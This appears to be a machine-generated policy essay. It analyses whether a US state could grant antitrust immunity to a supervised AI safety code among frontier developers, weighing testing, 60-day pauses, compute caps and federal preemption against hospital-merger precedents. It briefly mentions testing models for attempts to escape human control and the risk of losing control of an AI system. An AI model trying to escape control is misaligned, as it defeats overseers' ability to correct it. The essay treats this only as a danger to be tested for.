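Hospitals escape supervision because the state has no good way to punish them. If it revokes a hospital's certificate of public advantage, the hospital is freed from its price cap but keeps its monopoly, because enforcers can hardly separate two hospitals that have shared staff and buildings for a decade. Hospitals know this, and Garmon and Bhatt report that three of the four certificates they studied expired or were repealed after the hospitals lobbied. In Montana, the legislature ended supervision at Benefis's urging, over the attorney general's objection.

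Outsiders sometimes do better than the supervisor. In 2020 South Carolina's health department agreed to extend Palmetto's old certificate to cover the purchase of a competitor's hospital. A rival, Lexington Medical Center, challenged the decision, a state court held that the extension went beyond the purposes of the certificate law, and the buyer abandoned the purchase. Letting Hallam challenge the heater code in court might protect the landlord better than another inspector would.

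### How far this applies to AI

The hospital evidence applies best to quality. A supervisor could require frontier developers to keep their subscriptions at $20 a month, and the developers could comply while allowing fewer questions or answering them with a cheaper model. A pacing agreement makes this problem worse because its purpose is to delay better models. The supervisor would have to decide how much of the delay was necessary for safety, and a price cap would not help it do so.

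The effect of an agreement among AI developers would also be harder to measure. Economists could compare Benefis with hospitals in other towns, but if every frontier developer joined the same agreement, nobody could observe what they would have released without it. AI products also change too quickly for officials to write detailed terms. Tennessee amended Ballad's terms five times in seven years, even though hospital services such as hip replacements stay much the same. AI developers can replace their best models several times in that period.

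The hospital evidence is too pessimistic in one respect when applied to developers that agree to pause. The worst hospital price increases came after supervision ended, when the competitor had already disappeared. Developers that pause remain separate companies with their own staff and models, so an official who withdrew approval could expect them to start competing again. The threat to withdraw approval would therefore be credible, unless the developers had merged their research teams or come to depend on a shared laboratory.

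Post-and-hold suggests a further danger if a safety code required developers to file their launch dates with an official who showed them to rivals. Each developer could see that launching earlier would gain it little, because the others would launch earlier too. The filings would need to stay confidential until the models were on sale.

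## A state-supervised AI safety code, tested clause by clause

Amodei asked the federal government for help with antitrust law, but a state might be able to provide it without Washington. Seventeen days after his essay, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argued that state governments have the authority to let AI companies coordinate on safety measures without breaking federal antitrust law. For that to be true of a safety code, four premises have to hold:

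1. State-action immunity protects private conduct that meets the conditions of clear articulation and active supervision.
2. A state can set up such a scheme without permission from Congress or a federal agency. This is correct unless Congress has overridden the state's power over the subject.
3. AI safety is within the state's power to regulate. Few lawyers would dispute this for models on sale to the state's residents, but several dispute it for training that takes place elsewhere.
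4. One state's scheme can protect developers that sell in all fifty. Parker supports this as far as the Sherman Act goes, because California's raisin programme was immune even though it raised prices across the country. Other states and other countries have antitrust laws of their own.

The first two premises are sound, but a state does not give companies immunity merely by allowing them to cooperate. In Mondaq's *Can States Grant Federal Antitrust Immunity*, a critic of California's ride-hail law argues from the Ninth Circuit's decision against Seattle that declaring an exemption cannot replace a real regulatory programme. The criticism is weaker against the ride-hail law, under which officials review every agreement, than it would be against a one-page act allowing AI developers to agree on safety.

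The Sling, a website on competition policy, supports the deliberate use of Parker immunity. It argues that a legislature can democratically shift competition away from things that harm workers and businesses and towards things such as better service. On that view, a state could decide that AI developers should compete on how useful their models are, not on how quickly they finish safety tests.

### Six developers and four clauses

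Suppose six developers, A to F, sell access to frontier models throughout the United States. A, B, C and D make 90% of the sales and sign a safety code. E and F refuse to sign it. E publishes its models for anyone to download, and F is a young company still catching up.

A state with a tenth of the country's subscribers passes a law that lets developers propose safety codes. A new AI safety agency must approve, rewrite or reject each clause, and an approved clause binds every developer that sells a frontier model in the state. The legislature declares that regulation will replace competition over when models are trained and released, where this is necessary to reduce the risk of mass casualties or of losing control of an AI system. The agency then considers whether to extend the code to all six developers.

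| Clause | Could it be immune? | What the agency should decide |
|---|---|---|
| No release until a laboratory has tested the model | Yes | The tests, the pass mark and who may carry them out |
| A 60-day pause for all six when one model crosses a danger threshold | Yes, if an official confirms the danger and sets the length | When each developer may resume |
| A cap on training compute | Possibly, if the statute mentions compute | Which danger begins above the cap |
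| An exchange of prices and launch dates | No | To reject it |

#### Testing before release

The testing clause requires a six-week examination of each model for dangerous biological knowledge, hacking ability and attempts to escape human control. A developer may release its model on the day it passes. The clause delays products, but the statute plainly allows for this, so immunity depends on whether the agency chose the tests and the pass mark or just accepted what A's engineers submitted.

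AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a competitor's model clears it. Suppose the draft gives credit for the developer's ability to monitor its users and withdraw the model. E can do neither once people have downloaded its model, so it would fail even if the model were harmless. The agency could instead measure what each model can do after somebody has removed its safeguards. E might still fail, but because of a danger rather than the way it does business.

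A test can also restrict output by creating a queue. A laboratory that examines two models at a time, for six weeks each, can handle about 17 a year. If the six developers want to release 30 that year, 13 have to wait, and whoever arranges the queue decides which company launches first. The agency should therefore control the order itself and license a second laboratory.

#### The 60-day pause

Under the second clause, all six developers stop work on models of similar power for 60 days whenever one model crosses a threshold, such as breaking into a test copy of a hospital network without human help. Amodei's essay suggested a milder rule, which Holland & Knight describes as a series of capability checkpoints. Once a model has shown a particular ability, its developer must obtain certain safety certificates before going further. That rule holds back the model with the ability, while the clause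 also holds back five competitors.

If A's own report starts the pause, a private company supplies the number that triggers the legal formula, as wholesalers did under New York's liquor law, so an official must confirm the result. This need not delay the pause much. A can stop its own work immediately, because that requires no agreement. A duty officer could order the other five to stop within a day, on preliminary evidence, and the agency could confirm or cancel the order within two weeks.

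The length of the pause is harder to supervise. A pause limits output, so the agency has to work out how much of it the danger justifies and how much only protects the developers' profits.

Suppose the remedy is to seal the environments in which the developers test their models. A needs 40 days to do this, B 10, C 25, D 50, E 30 and F 15. If each developer may resume as soon as an inspector has approved its work, the six lose 170 days between them. Under the clause, which sets a uniform date, they lose 360. The extra 190 days make nobody safer, but they keep B and F from getting ahead of the slower companies. D, the slowest, has the most to gain.

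There is a safety argument for the uniform date. If A reports a dangerous result and then sees B resume a month before it does, A may not report the next one. The agency can address this by having its own staff present when the developers test their models. An agency that depends entirely on A's honesty may have to accept some of the 190 days to keep A reporting.

For the agreement to be immune, agency officials must be able to check whether the private proposal fits the state's policy, which here is to reduce two named risks. They do not have to make the best choice. If the agency approved 60 days because four companies had suggested that period, subscribers could argue that nobody had reviewed the substance.

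#### The cap on compute

The form of the limit in the third clause matters more than its size. Suppose A's largest training run so far used 90 units of compute and F's used 10. The four signatories propose that each developer may increase its compute by at most 20% a year. After three years A could use about 156 units and F about 17, which is less than a fifth of what A uses today. Like the cognac levy, this limit freezes everyone in their present position. A flat cap of 100 units would restrain A at once and leave F room to grow tenfold. The agency should refuse the percentage limit, and it should be suspicious if the leading companies strongly prefer it.

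Even a flat cap has an uncertain connection with danger. Training methods improve, so the same compute produces a more capable model each year. If the methods became twice as efficient in a year, a cap of 100 units would permit a model that needed 200 units when the agency set it. A cap that was right when set might protect nobody a year later, yet it would still save the developers money. If A, B, C and D would each have spent $3 billion on their next run and the cap holds each to $1 billion, they save $8 billion in total.

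The example statute mentions the timing of training and release but not the amount of compute. A judge might regard a compute cap as an ordinary result of regulating timing, but the legislature would be wise to authorize caps explicitly. The statute should also state that it covers developers' purchases, because chip makers could otherwise sue the developers as a buyers' cartel.

#### Prices and launch dates

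The signatories argue that under the fourth clause, a developer will not be tempted to rush if it knows its rivals' plans. That may be true, but cartels also restrain competition by sharing their members' plans. The clause fails the clear articulation requirement because an exchange of prices is not an ordinary result of a power to reduce the risk of mass casualties. The agency should strike it out and approve the code clause by clause, so that one bad clause does not endanger the others.

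The agency needs the launch dates to plan the laboratory's work and to judge who gains from a pause, but it should collect them from each developer separately and in confidence. The developers should be free to tell one another how a test failed. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC on sharing information about cyber threats covered technical material such as threat signatures, not prices, output, customers or strategic plans, and does not necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

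### Rules for the agency

A legislature could write most of these lessons into the statute to keep safety limits from becoming a source of profit. A pause should start only when a model produces a result that the agency has defined in advance and links in writing to a danger named in the statute. A trigger such as "when the signatories judge it prudent" would not be enough. Each developer should be able to resume when it passes an inspection. The 60 days would then be a maximum, and anyone who wanted a longer pause would have to persuade the agency with new evidence.

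Applying the same rule to everyone can still treat developers unequally. If a test costs $5 million, A pays 0.05% of its $10 billion annual revenue, while F pays a quarter of its $20 million. The agency could charge for tests in proportion to revenue. It should also forbid any limit that depends on a developer's past size, and let E and F challenge its decisions in court, since they have the most reason to notice when a clause helps their competitors.

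Officials can't apply any of this without seeing what happens inside the companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access much like an employee's, and he compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks, as Holland & Knight notes. The agency's staff would need the same access, including to test results, training records and launch plans made before a pause began. A company that had planned no launch for five months gives up little by agreeing to a two-month pause. Officials should also record prices and usage limits for models already on sale, since hospitals under a price cap have let quality fall.

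A small state could use safety reports collected by other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. States could also use the platform to find out whether a developer had told them different things.

Every approval should also expire, perhaps after six months for a cap and a year for a testing rule, unless the agency makes a new finding and gives its reasons. In the title insurance case, rates took effect when officials did nothing, whereas here inaction would end the restraint and the developers would go back to competing. However, an overworked agency might let a useful safety rule lapse, which is a reason to give the agency enough staff.

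The obvious experts to hire may have ties to the developers. The American Conservative points out that METR, a respected evaluator that says it takes no money from AI companies, receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Large technology companies are no more neutral, since AI Central reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. These ties don't prove that an evaluator would favour anyone, but the agency could require its staff to disclose them, pay staff from a levy on all six developers, and bar staff from working for any of the six for a year or two after they leave.

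### Before the agency approves

Suppose A, B, C and D begin talks in January, submit their draft in March and receive approval in June. The joint request is lawful petitioning, but if D holds back a finished model in April because the draft would require the delay, the June approval comes too late to protect the four. If the delay cost 5 million subscribers $2 a month each for two months, the loss is $20 million. Trebled damages are $60 million, and a court could make any one of the four pay the whole sum.

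The legislature could authorise the talks as well as the code, but the state would have to supervise the talks too. It could copy section 708 of the Defense Production Act, under which an official chairs the meetings and keeps a transcript. A simpler method is for each developer to send the agency its own proposal and for the agency to write the draft. The companies would then have little need to meet before June, and each should keep to its own launch plans until the agency has decided. A new state law would not help the defendants in Buist v. Anthropic, whose alleged agreement dates from September 2026.

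### Developers and data centres in other states

The state's order reaches E and F because they sell there, but they may train their models elsewhere. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. A state can therefore set conditions for products sold within its borders, even if those conditions change how people work outside them.

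Several writers think that the pork case does not cover rules on training AI. A farmer can keep one herd for California and another for everybody else, but an article in Lawfare says that developers cannot divide their training this way, so one state's training rules would in practice apply to the whole country. A post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment makes the same argument on grounds of cost, estimating that training a second frontier model to suit one region would be a billion-dollar undertaking. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026) argues more broadly that the Constitution prevents states from obstructing the conditions that a national market needs. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* comes from a16z, a venture capital firm with an obvious interest because it invests in AI companies, but it makes the standard legal point that courts may strike down a state law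 whose burden on interstate trade far exceeds its local benefits.

The testing clause holds up best against these objections. E can sell the same untested model in the other 49 states, and loses at most a tenth of its subscribers if it leaves this one. Testing also does not require E to train a second model. The pause and the cap are much more vulnerable, because they stop work in another state even if the resulting model is never sold in this one. The agency could rewrite them as conditions of sale, banning the sale in the state of any model trained during a pause or above the cap. That would be more like the pork law, but the objection that developers cannot train a separate model for one state would still apply. It might also be too weak to work, because a developer whose lead depends on its next model could give up a tenth of its sales for 60 days and keep training.

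Location also affects immunity. A state can hardly claim a restraint as its own act of government if it had no power to impose it. If a court held that the pause could not apply to data centres in other states, the developers that had jointly stopped work there would have an agreement with no valid state order behind it.

### Congress and the President

Congress can override a state scheme even if it satisfies the Commerce Clause. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), while legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills.

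President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the President nor the agency has that power. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law. But Colorado replaced its AI act with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department, so a state may give up a law that it could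 have defended.

The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in Congress, could remove the clause of the code that harms competition least and leave the two that harm it most. The bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from placing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The testing clause relies on outside laboratories, so it could easily count as auditing. The pause and the cap, on their face, fall outside all three areas.

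In November Trahan called for a different rule that would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which law is more protective. That question matters for a pause, since a subscriber and a safety researcher might give opposite answers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on another disputed provision, which would override state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

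Some advocates of state power would also leave this subject to the federal government. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that any federal override be narrow and that compliance with a federal regime not create immunity from state claims. But the areas in which it would leave states free to legislate do not include the dangers that the code addresses, which are cybersecurity, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

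### Other antitrust laws

The legislature that adopts the code can exempt it from the state's own antitrust law in the same statute, but it cannot change the laws of the other 49 states. Those laws mostly follow the federal rules, as the Technology Policy Institute's *Golden State Antitrust Warriors* explains, so a pause that breaks Section 1 will usually break them too. A subscriber in another state could sue there over a delay that her own legislators never approved. The developers would answer that they had obeyed a lawful order, but there is no settled rule on how much weight her judge should give another state's order. Several states could pass matching statutes, which would reduce the problem but involve more agencies.

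State attorneys general are unlikely to help. The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia sent a joint comment to the federal inquiry into new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A lawyers' summary on Mondaq reports that they opposed exceptions for particular industries, because these could shield some practices from scrutiny. It says they also opposed automatic protection for exchanges of information that use old or combined data or pass through an intermediary. This second objection would count against a code in which the testing laboratory told each developer what the others were planning.

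The attorneys general of California, New York, Tennessee and Virginia signed the comment, and the last two states had approved the Ballad hospital merger. The comment concerns federal guidelines, so it does not contradict a state scheme with its own supervisors. But it suggests how these officials would react if a neighbouring state's scheme delayed products for their own residents.

The comment also offers a test the agency could use. The attorneys general would permit a restraint only if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project, reasonably necessary to it, and "essential or at least an important part" of it. A promise not to release a model during a shared test could meet that standard because it serves a joint project, but a 60-day pause by five developers whose models have passed every test could not.

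An American state's approval has no force in Europe. The developers would face less risk there if the agency wrote the rules from their separate submissions, because a European authority would have to find an agreement or coordinated conduct before it could condemn them. If A, B, C and D had settled the 60 days among themselves, the agency's approval would not protect them, just as the French minister's approval did not protect the cognac board.

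### Existing state laws and SB 813

California and New York already regulate frontier developers, but neither state's law would support antitrust immunity for the code. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. According to Keith, Fiefia's proposal in Utah would do much the same. None of these laws provides for an agreement between competitors, so a court would find that the state had not clearly chosen to displace competition. The reports they require would still give a supervising agency useful evidence.

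California's SB 813 comes closer to a supervised code, though it has a different purpose. As Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the bill would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have used a certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against antitrust claims. The state would have chosen the certifiers and left individual certificates to them, which is roughly the arrangement that failed in the Oregon surgeon's case. If a certifier that depended on A's fees refused to certify E, and E alleged that the certifier and A had conspired, no official would have reviewed the refusal. Unlike the code, the scheme has the advantage of not requiring developers to promise their competitors anything.

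### The case against a supervised code

Law professor Volokh thinks that a state-backed cartel can be worse than a private one. Private cartels often collapse because a member cheats or a new company enters the market, but a state can prevent both by law indefinitely. In the example, E's refusal and F's arrival would have undone a private pause by the other four. By extending the code, the agency removes both threats.

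People whom such a scheme would affect share his suspicion. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that legislators, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. One expert the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Four companies with billions of dollars at stake will send better lawyers and engineers to the agency than F can, and they will keep sending them after the public loses interest.

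Antitrust officials doubt that the harmless part of the code needs protection. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, says that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Mondaq reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern. If they are right, developers can already share the details of a failed test, and immunity would matter mainly for the pause and the cap, which pose the greatest danger to buyers.

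The state could also regulate the developers directly. Another of the Chamber's experts rejected an exemption and called for rules that apply before a model reaches the market, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks themselves. An agency could write the testing rule as an ordinary regulation, after public comment, and apply it to all six companies at once, so the developers would not have to agree with one another.

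Under the conditions above, the agency already has to choose the tests, confirm the danger, decide when each company may resume, and hire people who can do all of this. An agency that can do this could also write the rules itself, which weakens supporters' argument that officials know less than developers and would write worse rules. If the agency lacks that ability, it could not protect buyers from the code.

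The code is less likely to be challenged in court than a state's regulation of data centres in another state, which would probably face a Commerce Clause suit almost immediately. Developers that helped write a limit on training are unlikely to attack it, but E and F, which did not sign the code, could still bring a Commerce Clause suit against it.
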